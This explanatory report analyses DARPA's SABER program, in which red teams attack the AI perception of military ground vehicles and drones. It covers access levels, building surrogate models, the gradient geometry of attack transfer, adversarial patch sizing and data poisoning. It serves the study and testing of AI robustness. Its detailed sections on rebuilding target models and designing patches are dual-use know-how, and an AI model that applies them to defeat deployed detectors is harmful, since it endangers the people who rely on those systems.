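# What AI red teams are told about the target before a government test, and the surrogate systems they prepare on

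## What a red team can know about its target, and how a surrogate works

An AI red team is a group authorized to attack an AI system as an adversary would, in order to find its weaknesses. Several governments now use such teams, and before each test the organizers must decide how much to tell the team about the target and what the team will practice on. Both questions came up in March 2025, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, was recruiting contractors for SABER, a program of attacks on ground vehicles and drones that rely on AI. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder asked what sort of information about the target would be available before the test and whether there would be a surrogate system. DARPA promised general information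 and said only that a surrogate was possible.

How useful that answer is to a contractor depends on what there is to know about an AI system and on how well an attack developed on one model works against another.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the solicitation the bidders asked about, describes an AI red team as experts who emulate a potential adversary and try various ways of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in the AI parts of a system. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) uses a definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which adds that the group is authorized to do so. SABER's red team consists of performers, which are organizations under contract to do research in a government program, and a government team. The performers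 develop attack techniques and combine them into a toolkit, and the government team works beside them and carries out the attacks. The target system is the AI system they attack, which SABER's papers call the AI system under test, or ASUT. A separate blue team brings it to the exercise.

### Four levels of access

Suppose the target is a rotary-wing drone with a camera and an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each a class name and a confidence score. DARPA's solicitation uses a similar drone to illustrate where an AI system is open to attack. The red team wants the detector to miss a parked truck. The team's method depends on its access level, meaning how much of the detector it can see or use. DARPA told bidders that SABER would experiment with four levels.

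| Access level | What the team holds on the drone's detector | How it can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The detector itself: its architecture, its weights and its training data | Compute how each pixel affects the detector's error and choose the most damaging change |
| Gray-box | Part of that, for example the architecture and some of the training images, without the weights | Train a close copy and attack the copy |
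| Black-box | No inside knowledge, but a way to submit images and read the boxes that come back | Submit many variations and keep those that lower the truck's score, or train a copy on the answers |
| Hidden-box | No inside knowledge and no chance to submit images before the attack | Attack a stand-in and hope that the result carries over |

The white-box level is unrealistic for most adversaries. Testers use it mainly because it shows how a system holds up against the worst-case attacker, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The taxonomy's definition of white-box also includes knowledge of the defenses, so a white-box team would know about any filter that cleans the drone's images before the detector receives them.

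The term "gray-box" covers a range of access, and writers define its limits differently. Vassilev and colleagues include an attacker who has the model and its parameters but lacks the training data. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) excludes anyone with full access to the parameters. The narrower definition seems better for discussing preparation, because a team that has the weights can compute almost everything a white-box attack needs, even without the training data.

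With black-box access, the red team's method depends on what the detector returns. If it returns confidence scores, the team can make small changes to the image, see how the score changes, and estimate from many such trials which pixels matter. If it returns only final labels, the team has to search for the boundary between "truck" and "no truck" by seeing which changes flip the label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is easy to do with a model behind a web interface, but it could be more than a whole exercise allows if a drone has to fly over a real truck for each query.

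Hidden-box is the least settled of the four terms. The NIST taxonomy has only three levels, and hidden-box is not one of them. A bidder asking about SABER's access levels wrote "no box", and DARPA replied with "hidden-box", but neither the FAQ nor the solicitation's table of definitions explains the term. The table above uses the natural reading, that the team cannot query the target before attacking, but DARPA may mean something more specific.

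Part of the difficulty is that some research already used "black-box" for this case. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, call their attacker black-box but allow it no queries, which they consider the most realistic assumption. Most readers of the NIST taxonomy would instead picture someone typing inputs into a running system. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) criticized this inconsistency and asked that papers on black-box attacks state exactly how much access they allow. The same request makes sense for test reports.

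An access level also describes only where a team starts. DARPA's solicitation allows teams to extract a model's weights from a system by cyber means and use them to improve a later attack. A team could therefore begin the week with hidden-box access and end it with white-box access, and a report that gave only the starting level would omit that important change.

### Information, access and a practice system

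The bidder's question mentions information and a surrogate. It does not mention access, and the three are easy to run together.

Information is what the team can read, such as a specification sheet, the name of the detector's architecture or the resolution of the camera. Access is what the team can do with the target, such as submitting images, copying the weights or opening up the hardware. A practice system is a separate object that the team can query as often as it likes, break and repair without touching the target. Organizers can grant any one of these and withhold the others. One team might get a full design manual but no access to the target drone until the day of the test. Another might get an account for uploading images but no documents. A third might get only last year's model of the same drone, and could well be the best prepared of the three.

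The color names blur these distinctions because they mix knowledge with access. Vassilev and colleagues separate the two in their classification, where the ability to submit queries is one of six attacker capabilities and knowledge is a separate dimension. But they still use both to define a black-box attack, as one in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and might have query access.

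A red team can be told about many parts of its target. The drone's detector is part of a pipeline that collects images, stores them, retrains the model and sends new versions to the aircraft. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, SABER's program manager, Bastian (2025), marks eight points on such a pipeline where an attacker could interfere, from the terrain in front of the sensors to the training database. For the model alone, Demontis and colleagues divide the attacker's possible knowledge into four parts: the training data; the features, or the form in which the model receives its input; the learning algorithm, including the quantity it minimizes; and the parameters learned in training.

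A surrogate is a stand-in for the target on which a team develops attacks before the test. A team that trains its own surrogate has to guess whatever it doesn't know about the target. The team that wants to hide the truck knows that the detector takes pixels as input, but it doesn't know the training images or the architecture, so it collects its own aerial photographs and trains a public detector on them. Each piece of advance information replaces one of these guesses with a fact, so good documents make for a better homemade surrogate. A team that gets a good surrogate from the organizers has less need of documents.

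A government-supplied surrogate comes from the test's organizers, while a performer can buy, build or train its own. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, were among the early researchers to train a surrogate on the target's own answers, which requires black-box access. Other researchers train several different models without querying the target and look for an attack that works on all of them, which a hidden-box team can also do. Surrogates have also worked outside the laboratory's standard datasets. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who evaded the security company Proofpoint's email protection system by training a shadow model, another name for a surrogate, and applying what they learned from it to the real system.

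### How an attack carries over from one model to another

An attack transfers when a team develops it on one model and it also succeeds on the target. It is not obvious that this should happen, since the two models may share no weights or training images. Demontis and colleagues explain it using only a little geometry.

The detector receives the drone's image of the truck as a long list of pixel values. Its loss on that image measures how wrong its output is. The loss is low when the detector correctly draws a box around the truck and high when it misses the truck. The attacker wants to raise the loss with a small change to the image.

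1. The gradient of the target's loss, written g, records for each pixel value how fast the loss rises as that value goes up. The length of the gradient, ‖g‖, measures how sensitive the detector is to small changes in this particular image.
2. If the attacker changes the image by δ, the loss rises by about δ · g: multiply each pixel's change by its slope and add up the results.
3. Now fix the total length of the change at ε, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A white-box team does best by pushing exactly in the direction of g, and the loss then rises by about ε‖g‖.
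4. A team with only a surrogate cannot compute g. It computes the surrogate's gradient instead, makes a change of the same length ε in that direction, and uses the altered image on the target.
5. On the target, only the part of the push that lies along g counts. The loss rises by about ε‖g‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients.

Dividing the last result by the white-box result gives cos θ. To this approximation, the effect of a surrogate attack relative to one with full knowledge depends only on the angle between the gradients.

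If ‖g‖ is 2 and ε is 0.5, the white-box team raises the target's loss by 1.0. If cos θ is 0.25, an angle of about 75.5 degrees, the surrogate team raises it by 0.25, a quarter as much. To match the white-box team, it needs a change of length 2, four times as large. At a cosine of zero, its work has no effect on the target, and at a negative cosine, the altered image is easier for the detector than the original. Two models with a cosine of 0.25 still have a lot in common, because two directions chosen at random in an image with a million pixel values would typically have a cosine of about 0.001.

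An attack that produces a quarter of the rise in loss may succeed just as often, or not at all. Suppose the detector stops detecting the truck once its loss has gone up by 0.8. The white-box attack succeeds, but the surrogate attack fails until the team raises ε to 1.6. If a rise of 0.2 were enough, both attacks would have worked from the start, and nobody would have noticed the difference between them. How much a poor surrogate hurts the team therefore depends on how large a change the team can make. A team that can paint the truck's whole roof can use a worse surrogate than one that has to stay inconspicuous.

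The formula also shows why someone who learns only that the red team failed cannot tell whether the drone is robust or the team practiced on a poor surrogate. The effect on the target is the product of ε, ‖g‖ and cos θ, where ‖g‖ depends only on the target and cos θ depends on both the target and the surrogate. With ε at 0.5, a rise of 0.25 could come from a fragile detector and a poor surrogate (‖g‖ = 2, cos θ = 0.25) or from a detector four times as robust and a perfect surrogate (‖g‖ = 0.5, cos θ = 1).

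Demontis and colleagues tested the geometry by experiment. In one set of trials, the models had to tell handwritten eights from nines. The researchers trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on a different 5,900, and never queried a target. The more closely a surrogate's gradients aligned with its target's, the closer the surrogate-based attack came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack, and the correlation was statistically significant. A second set of trials, on detecting malicious Android apps, confirmed the main findings.

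They also found that for evasion attacks, which alter the input to a finished model, simpler surrogates worked better on average than complex ones, even when the researchers trained them on a fifth of the data. They attribute this to the many local bumps in a complex model's loss, which shift when the model is retrained on a fresh sample of data, so an attack that exploits one may not work on any other model. For poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data, the best surrogates generally matched the target's complexity, and they advise attackers to find out how strongly the target's developers penalized complexity in training. A specification sheet that includes this detail could therefore be very useful to a team that plans to poison the drone's training images, but of little use to the team with the paint.

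### Where the approximation fails

The derivation treats the loss as linear, which is reasonable when the change to the image is tiny or the model is close to linear. Otherwise, the gradient at the original image becomes a less reliable guide to the loss as the attacker moves away from that image. The worked example compensates for a poor surrogate by making the change four times larger, but the formula is less reliable for larger changes, so the factor of four is only a rough estimate of the increase needed.

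The ratio cos θ also holds only for the measure of length used above. If the rule instead limits how much each pixel may change, or how many pixels may change, the best direction and the ratio are both different, although the alignment of the gradients still matters in a similar way. The derivation also ignores the limits on pixel values. For example, a pixel that is already white cannot get any whiter. A printed patch on a truck roof breaks several of these assumptions because it makes a very large change in one small region.

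An attack built on a surrogate sometimes does more damage than one built on the target itself, although by the formula this cannot happen, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues saw it in some of their poisoning trials, and they note that others had seen the same with evasion. Real attacks take many small steps uphill and can get stuck on a minor peak. A smoother surrogate has fewer such peaks and can lead the attack to a better spot on the target. White-box results are therefore a worst case only to the extent that the attack method can make good use of full knowledge of the target.

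A red team cannot measure cos θ, because that would require the target's gradient, which it doesn't have. Anyone who holds both models can compute the angle quickly without running an attack, so a government that supplied a surrogate could publish cos θ next to the test result. This would help distinguish a robust drone from a badly prepared team.

How far these results apply to the drone is uncertain. The experiments used two-class models for digits, Android apps and faces, and drew the surrogate's training data from the same source as the target's. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* criticizes the even more favorable practice of testing transfer between models trained on the same dataset, and concludes that the resulting estimates are probably too optimistic. A contractor who collects public aerial photographs to imitate a military detector has training data much less like the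 target's. Object detectors are also harder to fool than models that assign one label to an image, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, because the attack has to defeat many candidate boxes at different scales and, outdoors, survive changes in distance, angle and light. Attackers can prepare for those changes by optimizing over many simulated views of the truck. This makes the attack robust to the weather and the flight path, but doesn't correct errors in the surrogate.

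## What DARPA's SABER program tells its red team

In most published attacks on AI, the attacker has the model from the start. DARPA says in the SABER solicitation that this research skips two hard steps, obtaining the model's weights and delivering the attack to the model in the field. Laboratory results therefore give only an upper bound on what an adversary could do. DARPA set up SABER to find out how close a red team can come to that bound against ground and air vehicles outdoors. Both steps depend on what the team knows about the vehicle, and DARPA plans to vary that knowledge during the program.

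In its slides for bidders, DARPA hypothesizes that a red team using four kinds of technique can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. The four are physical objects such as printed patches, adversarial AI (inputs computed to cause errors), cyber intrusion, and electronic warfare, which disrupts sensors with radio waves and other emissions. DARPA limits the targets to ground and air systems that the military could field within one to three years, according to the program's web page, *SABER*. The program pays only for attacks, and DARPA told bidders that it had no interest in defenses, although the red team will share its findings with the vehicles' owners.

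### Three teams and two targets

SABER has three technical teams. The contractors form the first, and one of them builds the toolkit. The second, the blue team, is made up of research groups that already work for DARPA or the government and lend their vehicles to the program. DARPA planned to draw the third, the government team, from national laboratories, federally funded research centers and government specialists.

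The government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the damage. Planners need to know a good deal about the vehicle. DARPA promised that everything the contractors and the government team create would be fully shared within the red team, but it is unclear whether this includes what the planners learn about the target. If the planners and the attackers are the same people, a hidden-box trial would require them to ignore what they know. Separating the two groups would solve the problem, but DARPA's public papers do not mention doing this.

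In the first exercise, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of an autonomous ground vehicle navigating rough terrain to a goal. In the second, it tries to make a rotary-wing drone's reconnaissance or strike missions fail. DARPA gave each exercise nine months, with one-week experiments in months one, three, six and nine. The government team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to establish a baseline. The contractors' techniques are first used in month three.

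The program lasts 24 months, including four months of preparation before the ground exercise and two months of wrap-up after the drone exercise. A contractor has about half a year before its work is first tested against the vehicle, then two or three months between most experiments to revise it. If a fact about the target arrives three months late, the contractor can lose an entire revision period.

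### What DARPA told the bidders

DARPA had answered about a hundred questions from bidders by March 31, 2025. Bidders asked about advance information and a surrogate (question 30), the AI components of the government team's systems (question 17), and the system under attack (question 36). DARPA promised "general information" in all three answers. It never listed what that would include, but it explained in answer 30 that the red team would need the information to prepare.

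Answer 63 is a little more specific. The bidder asked about the AI infrastructure, meaning the computers and software behind the pipeline. DARPA said it would provide nothing on this before awarding the contracts, but that the general information provided afterwards would cover the infrastructure as well as the vehicle.

The bidders therefore had to propose and price attacks on a pipeline they knew little about. One asked whether DARPA wanted concrete attacks or a record of varied experience, with the team choosing its attacks once it understood the target better. DARPA welcomed both, because it was deciding whom to hire for a team. This seems a sensible way to choose contractors when the buyer will not describe the target, though it favors organizations that have worked on similar military vehicles and can guess the missing details.

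Question 80 was about when the vehicles' owners would start to provide details, and what kind of details. DARPA answered only the part about timing, saying the details would come at program launch and again once it had planned the exercises. The later details could well be more useful for designing a physical attack, since only a planned exercise has a route, a season and a set of objects along the way. Because the drone exercise starts nine months after the ground exercise, details about the drone may reach the contractors while they are still busy with the ground vehicle.

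DARPA gave even less information in response to some requests. One bidder asked whether the drone's protection against jamming relied on radio sensors or on vision, and DARPA declined to elaborate. Another asked whether to expect active countermeasures, and DARPA said only that it would experiment with how stealthy the attacks were. Knowing about these defenses would help a contractor decide which attacks to drop.

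DARPA will also deliberately vary how much it tells the red team during the exercises. In answer 46, it commits to trying all four access levels. When a bidder asked about access to the blue team's hardware, simulations and specifications (question 73), DARPA replied that each exercise would include different levels of access to the blue team's infrastructure. Question 96 was about whether contractors could track the vehicles, in real time or between runs, and what the other teams would tell them. DARPA answered that the red team would learn from the results of its attacks but would have no back-and-forth with the blue team. It also said it would provide different amounts of information about the target to study the effect of different access levels.

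Anyone who attends an experiment needs at least a Secret clearance. A university may put permanent residents on the project but must keep them away from the classified parts, so some of the people who develop an attack may know less about the target than the colleagues who take it to the test site. The solicitation also gives a bidder's sites up to 90 days after the award to obtain approval for storing Secret material. If the details released at program launch are Secret, a site that needs the full 90 days would be without them for most of the four months of preparation.

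### What each fact decides

The public papers describe the targets in more detail than "general information" suggests. DARPA's slides compare the two vehicles on the characteristics that matter most for an attack.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| View | From the ground | From the air |
| Light | Ambient light and the vehicle's own | Ambient light only |
| Sensors | Optical, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar, vegetation index | Optical, possibly thermal |
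| Motion | Two dimensions, constrained | Three dimensions, unconstrained |
| Where the red team can deliver effects | Along predictable paths | From any direction of approach |

The form an attack must take depends on the target's sensors. A printed patch changes what a color camera records, but a thermal camera registers heat, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses. If a patch makes a boulder look like flat ground to the camera, the lidar data still shows the boulder's shape. When a bidder asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough, DARPA replied that the red team would have to consider effects on several. The vegetation index compares how strongly a surface reflects near-infrared and red light, which separates living plants from most other things, so a green plastic bush might fool the camera but fail this test. The index appears in the slides but not in the solicitation's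 list of likely sensors, so a contractor who had read only the solicitation would not have planned for it.

The solicitation lists GPS among the ground vehicle's likely sensors, so a contractor could spend the whole preparation period on jamming or faking GPS signals. That might barely slow the vehicle down if it comes from RACER, DARPA's program for off-road self-driving. *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* (Daigle, 2026) describes RACER's product as software that can drive any suitably equipped vehicle across difficult terrain without GPS or premapped routes. The bidder who asked about defeating one sensor assumed that the vehicle would come from RACER, and DARPA did not correct the assumption.

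The size, shape and placement of a physical attack depend on viewing angle and motion. A ground vehicle's cameras view upright surfaces from a low height, and the terrain limits where it can drive, so the red team can pick a spot beside the route and work out in advance the distance and angle from which the cameras will see it. A drone can approach from any side and at different heights, so a flat patch has to work from many more viewpoints.

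Height also determines how much of the patch's detail reaches the model. Suppose the drone's camera looks straight down from 100 meters with a field of view of 60 degrees and 4,000 pixels across the frame. The frame covers about 115 meters of ground, so a patch one meter wide takes up about 35 pixels. If the detector first shrinks each frame to 640 pixels across, as small detectors often do, the patch shrinks to five or six pixels and any fine pattern on it is lost. From 10 meters, the same patch would cover about 55 pixels after shrinking. A contractor can calculate the patch it needs if it knows the flying height and the detector's input size. Without that information, it may print a patch that cannot work.

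Lighting also affects which attacks work. The drone has no lights, so after dark a printed patch is useless against its optical camera. If the drone carries a thermal camera, which the slides call optional, the team needs something warm or cold for a night mission. The ground vehicle has lamps, so a glossy patch that works at noon may reflect them at night and look like something else.

DARPA told bidders they could reasonably assume that the onboard hardware would be a graphics processor running a small discriminative model, which classifies or detects rather than generates. This narrows the range of public models that a contractor could sensibly practice on. The cyber specialists also learn roughly what kind of device they would have to break into to copy the weights. Contractors would have needed to prepare differently for a custom chip, partly because developers often round a model's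 weights to fit such chips, which slightly changes how the model behaves.

Whether poisoning is worth trying depends on the training pipeline. Each exercise will include a working pipeline for retraining the model. A bidder asked DARPA to guarantee that the blue team would train on the red team's poisoned data. DARPA gave no guarantee, but said it would test poisoned data pipelines. Data planted during one experiment can affect the model in the next only if the model's owners collect it, fail to filter it out and retrain in the two or three months between. If the poisoning has no visible effect, a red team that does not know the retraining schedule cannot tell whether a filter caught its data or nobody used it.

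In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian, SABER's program manager, argued that work on securing AI systems had focused too much on the model. General information about the model alone would do little to help a red team attack the rest of the pipeline.

The contractors also need to know which parts of the vehicle are AI, because SABER's rules allow them to alter the model's weights so that the vehicle steers badly, but not to attack the steering directly. The slides divide the ground vehicle's software into perception, which locates the vehicle and maps its surroundings; planning, which determines where it can drive; and low-level control. Planning includes an estimate of the vehicle's own uncertainty, which could be very useful to a team trying to reduce its speed. If the vehicle slows down whenever it is uncertain about the ground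 ahead, the team may only need to make the scene confusing, rather than make the vehicle mistake a rock for grass.

A person will supervise the vehicles, and DARPA intends to consider that person's decisions when it judges the red team. The supervisor may step in if an attack stops a vehicle, but might blame bad terrain if the attack only slows it by a fifth. To choose between these attacks, the red team would want to know what the supervisor sees on the screen and when he or she may take over.

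### White-box trials without weights in advance

One rule in the solicitation is hard to reconcile with the four access levels. DARPA wrote that it would not give system access "a priori". For example, it would not provide database credentials, sensors with backdoors already installed, or model weights before the attack. Nineteen days later, in the FAQ, DARPA promised white-box trials, which require the weights.

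DARPA probably uses "white-box" in its ordinary sense, which includes access to the model's weights, and not loosely for a team that has full design documents but no weights. In the solicitation, DARPA criticizes earlier research for assuming "full white box access to model weights".

DARPA may instead have changed its mind, since the FAQ is the later document. But a clause in the solicitation gives the announcement precedence over its attachments and the websites it incorporates wherever they disagree. The clause may not cover the FAQ, and because it governs the competition for contracts, it might not bind DARPA once the exercises begin. Still, the FAQ was a weaker basis than the announcement for a bidder to expect weights in advance.

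The red team could also obtain white-box access by stealing the weights, which the rules permit, and DARPA told bidders that gaining access was part of the attack. Neither document describes any other route to the weights. But a theft can fail, and to compare the four access levels, DARPA would have to be sure that the white-box trial will take place. Its promise to provide different amounts of information suggests that the organizers will set the level rather than let it depend on whether a theft succeeds.

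The red team could start an exercise with little information about the target and receive its weights for a later experiment. That would fit both documents, provided that "a priori" means before the team's first attack. The solicitation calls for a toolkit that can work with little knowledge of the target and use more as it becomes available. Such a toolkit would suit a mid-exercise release of the weights, but it would equally suit a theft of them.

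The text suggests that the red team starts without access and gains it during the exercise. DARPA describes the team gaining access through theft. The government may also release access later, but this is an inference from its plan to compare access levels. Neither document indicates that contractors will have the target's weights in their own laboratories during the first months of preparation, so they have to prepare for the early experiments as a gray-box team at best.

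SABER's score, ARTE, counts the time and cost of an attack as well as the damage, so stealing the weights should count against a team in a way that receiving them from the organizers does not. Two white-box attacks that do the same damage could therefore earn different scores solely because of how the teams obtained the weights.

Moving from less access to more also makes the results harder to interpret. A team cannot unlearn the weights once it has seen them, and because the whole red team shares its work, no uninformed group remains for later hidden-box trials. The natural order is therefore to run hidden-box trials first and white-box trials last. But the toolkit improves over the same nine months, and DARPA expects the score to rise from one experiment to the next. If the team does best in month nine, it will be hard to tell whether better tools or greater knowledge of the target caused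 the improvement.

DARPA could separate the effects of the new tools and the new information by rerunning the old tools with the new information, or by having the blue team swap in a freshly trained model. One of its slides mentions design of experiments, a statistical method for varying several factors so that their effects can be told apart. But that slide compares the two vehicles and has no schedule of access levels.

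### The contracts and the likely dates

DARPA awarded BAE Systems a SABER contract worth $3,888,370 on February 1, 2026. Lockheed Martin received one worth up to $4,699,075 the same month, according to HigherGov's government contract database entry *HR001126CE029* (2026), which lists 51 bids. The contracts pay for attacks, so the headline of Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) is misleading. The article covered both awards in March and noted that more might follow.

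On May 4, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attacks and take part in field tests. Its partner is Scientific Systems Company, which works on autonomous systems. The three contracts total about $12.6 million. DARPA planned to hire a single contractor for the toolkit, but the public notices do not name that contractor. Kitware's description of its work fits the group that develops attack techniques.

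The Lockheed Martin contract runs from February 1, 2026 to January 31, 2028, and HigherGov (2026) gives the same dates for BAE's. These dates span 24 months, the length of the program. DARPA has not published a calendar, so all the dates in the table below are inferred by assuming that it counts the program's months from February 2026.

| Program month | Event | Inferred date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kickoff meeting | February 2026 |
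| 5 | Ground vehicle, baseline | June 2026 |
| 7 | Ground vehicle, second experiment | August 2026 |
| 10 | Ground vehicle, third experiment | November 2026 |
| 13 | Ground vehicle, fourth experiment | February 2027 |
| 14 | Drone, baseline | March 2027 |
| 16 | Drone, second experiment | May 2027 |
| 19 | Drone, third experiment | August 2027 |
| 22 | Drone, fourth experiment | November 2027 |
| 23 | Wrap-up meeting | December 2027 |

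By this count, two experiments should have taken place by early October 2026, but the count could easily be off by some months. SABER was already behind its original plan. The solicitation set a proposal deadline of May 6, 2025, while HigherGov (2025) lists June 3, and DARPA had hoped for a kickoff in early November of that year. If DARPA waited for Kitware before starting the schedule, the experiments could be delayed by up to three more months.

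DARPA told bidders to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to West Point, New York, and to assume that the ground exercise would take place on the West Coast. If the inferred dates are right, the contractors will first use their techniques against the ground vehicle in late summer and will need them to work again in a Seattle winter, so a patch tuned to August sunlight may have to be redesigned by February.

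As of early October 2026, there appear to be no public reports on any of the experiments or on what the general information contains. Contractors need DARPA's permission to publish anything about their SABER work, and some of that work is classified Secret, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that the experiments haven't begun.

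## SABER's surrogate system: supplied by the government or built by the performer

DARPA answered the bidder's question about a surrogate by saying that the government team "may provide a surrogate system", but that performers should be prepared to use their own. A performer therefore has to budget for a surrogate it may not need, or risk having nothing to practice on.

DARPA's answers about equipment leave performers in much the same position. When a bidder asked for a place to train and test models (question 68), DARPA said there would be one at each exercise, but that performers should be ready to bring their own. For development tools, cloud computing and onboard processors (question 70), it promised shared facilities at the events and told performers to have their own for research. In question 81, a bidder asked for sample systems or sensors, to study their chips and communication paths,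 and asked whether to budget for commercial parts instead. DARPA replied that the government team would provide "some things" but that it "wouldn't hurt" to budget for equipment.

The government's firm commitments cover only the exercise weeks. Performers work at their own sites between events, when they most need a surrogate system. A performer should already have printed its patches by the time it can use the government's test bed.

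DARPA has not explained what it means by a "surrogate system", which could be a set of sensor recordings, a simulator, a trained model or a whole vehicle. DARPA's *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal of High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomy* (2022) uses "surrogate" for a ten-ton vehicle that stands in for a combat vehicle, so answer 30 may refer to hardware. A vehicle with the right computers but the wrong model would be very useful to the cyber specialists but of little use to the patch designers. The rule against distributing weights before an attack prevents the government from supplying an exact copy of the target's model, but probably allows a model with the same architecture and different training data.

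### What a performer could build from

RACER, DARPA's off-road program, is the obvious starting point for the ground vehicle, although DARPA never confirmed that the target comes from it. DARPA's slide on the ground vehicle lists voxel mapping (dividing the surroundings into small cubes), estimates of which ground is passable, and planning at several ranges. A RACER team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has published work on software with similar parts, but these are common in off-road robotics, so the match is only suggestive.

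RACER's hardware is well documented. DARPA gave RACER teams modified Polaris RZR all-terrain vehicles with several lidars, pairs of stereo cameras, color and infrared cameras, radar and a box of graphics processors. *RoadRunner M&M* (Patel, Frey and colleagues, 2024) names the parts in the JPL version: four MultiSense S27 cameras, three Velodyne VLP-32C lidars and four GeForce RTX 3080 graphics cards.

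They also describe their perception model in enough detail to rebuild it. The model takes four color images, each reduced to 396 by 640 pixels, and a voxel map made from lidar scans. It predicts the height of the ground and the risk of driving over it, out to 50 meters at fine resolution and 100 meters at coarse resolution. It has 19.5 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and they trained it on a single A100 graphics processor. It processes the images with EfficientNet-B0, a public network with public starting weights.

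A performer would have much more trouble with the training labels. To make them, JPL's older driving software, X-Racer, rated the terrain, and the researchers then improved each rating with what the sensors recorded over the following minute. X-Racer's rules are hand-tuned to what this particular vehicle can drive over (Frey, Patel and colleagues, 2024, *RoadRunner*). A performer without X-Racer would have to label the terrain some other way, and its copy might treat tall grass as an obstacle where the original drives through. The two models would then have the same architecture but differ in what they rate as dangerous, which matters a lot for an attack meant to make the vehicle slow down.

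Public training data is plentiful, though it fits the target poorly. In *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, Min, Mei and colleagues (2025) present what they believe is the largest off-road driving dataset, with 57,808 frames recorded in sunshine, rain, fog, snow and darkness. JPL needed only about 8,000 samples to train its model. But Min and colleagues recorded their frames in China from a Mazda sedan with one color camera, so a model trained on them would have learned from a different viewpoint and different vegetation. *TartanDrive 2.0* (2024) is closer to RACER, with data from a Yamaha all-terrain vehicle carrying two Velodyne VLP-32 lidars, and it includes a 3D scan of the vehicle. For radar, a performer could use *STONE Dataset* (2026), which combines three imaging radars with six color cameras and a lidar.

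RACER's own recordings would be better than any of these. By January 2022, DARPA had collected over 100 terabytes of data from more than 500 kilometers of terrain and shared it with the RACER teams. DARPA has not described this data as public. The government could give the recordings to SABER's performers without building anything new, and even a small part might improve their homemade models more than a long specification sheet would.

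The vehicles a performer could use as a drivable surrogate vary widely in price. Rana, Thorpe and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaTruck* that a Stallion, a full-size off-road vehicle, costs around $150,000 with its sensors and software, while their own vehicle, built on a one-fifth-scale hobby chassis, costs about $9,000. A small vehicle can test a small patch fairly, because a patch 20 centimeters wide seen from 4 meters fills the same angle as one a meter wide seen from 20 meters. But the surrounding grass is still full size, so it looks five times as tall relative to the patch as it would in a full-size test.

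Simulators are another option. According to The Robot Report, the simulation company Duality worked on DARPA's simulation effort for RACER, and JPL's team planned to use Duality's Falcon simulator in the program's second phase. Rana and colleagues also develop software in simulators, but they still check it on the vehicle because tire grip on dirt and vegetation varies by site and is hard to measure. This limits what simulators can show for SABER, since one may correctly show that a patch confuses the camera but still be wrong about how much the vehicle slows down.

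Two companies that grew out of RACER research, Field AI and Overland AI, might have software closer to the target than anything a performer could build in four months. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) promotes the technology to private investors, and a performer could ask to license it. Either company might refuse, though, because the performer would be planning to attack something similar.

Performers have less information about the drone. DARPA's slide about it credits pictures to Skydio, an American drone maker, but a picture credit is weak evidence about the target. A performer could buy a Skydio model, but would risk preparing on the wrong drone if it relied on the credit alone.

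### The case for a supplied surrogate

DARPA's public papers contain no argument for either kind of surrogate, so the arguments on both sides are this report's own analysis, based on the program's rules and on how attacks transfer.

The main argument for a supplied surrogate is that it can match the target more closely. The government team can ask the blue team for help in finding out which cameras the vehicle carries, which architecture the model uses and what terrain it was trained for. If the surrogate is built to match, its gradients should be closer to the target's, and more of an attack's effect should carry over. The red team would also spend its four months of preparation on attacks, whereas a performer that starts with public datasets could easily spend half that time getting a vehicle to drive.

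DARPA would save money as well. Its contract with BAE Systems reimburses the company's costs, because DARPA judged the research too uncertain for a fixed price. If BAE builds a surrogate under the contract, the government will probably pay for it, and may pay again when the next performer builds another. A $150,000 vehicle is less than 4 percent of a contract the size of Kitware's, so the project could afford the hardware, and the engineers' time is probably the larger expense.

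A common surrogate also lets the red team compare techniques. Suppose one performer's patch slows its own stand-in by 30 percent and another's slows a different stand-in by 20 percent. The first patch may be better, or the first stand-in may be easier to fool. If both performers test on the same model, the integrator that builds the toolkit can tell which patch is better, at least for that model. RACER is a precedent, since DARPA gave its three teams the same type of vehicle and shared recordings, and planned to provide baseline software. But those teams were building the autonomy themselves, so DARPA had no reason to hide it from them.

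An enemy could get a copy as good as a supplied surrogate, because armies lose equipment. This seems to weaken the usual objection that no enemy would have one. In November 2025, soldiers at the National Training Center sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance, and the program's manager, Stuart Young, said the robots could replace scouts who would otherwise go 12 or 15 kilometers into enemy territory. An enemy could capture a vehicle on such a mission and study it for months. A red team supplied with a surrogate based on last year's model would be a reasonable imitation of that enemy.

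### The case for building one

A performer that builds its own surrogate simulates a different enemy, one that has never captured a vehicle and works from published papers and purchased parts. This enemy is also worth simulating, because nobody can estimate the risk of publishing details of military AI without trying to exploit them. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and a defense innovation institute in Beijing are two of the institutions behind the dataset by Min and colleagues. Their paper is about driving and contains no attacks, but it shows that defense researchers outside the United States already gather the kind of data a surrogate needs.

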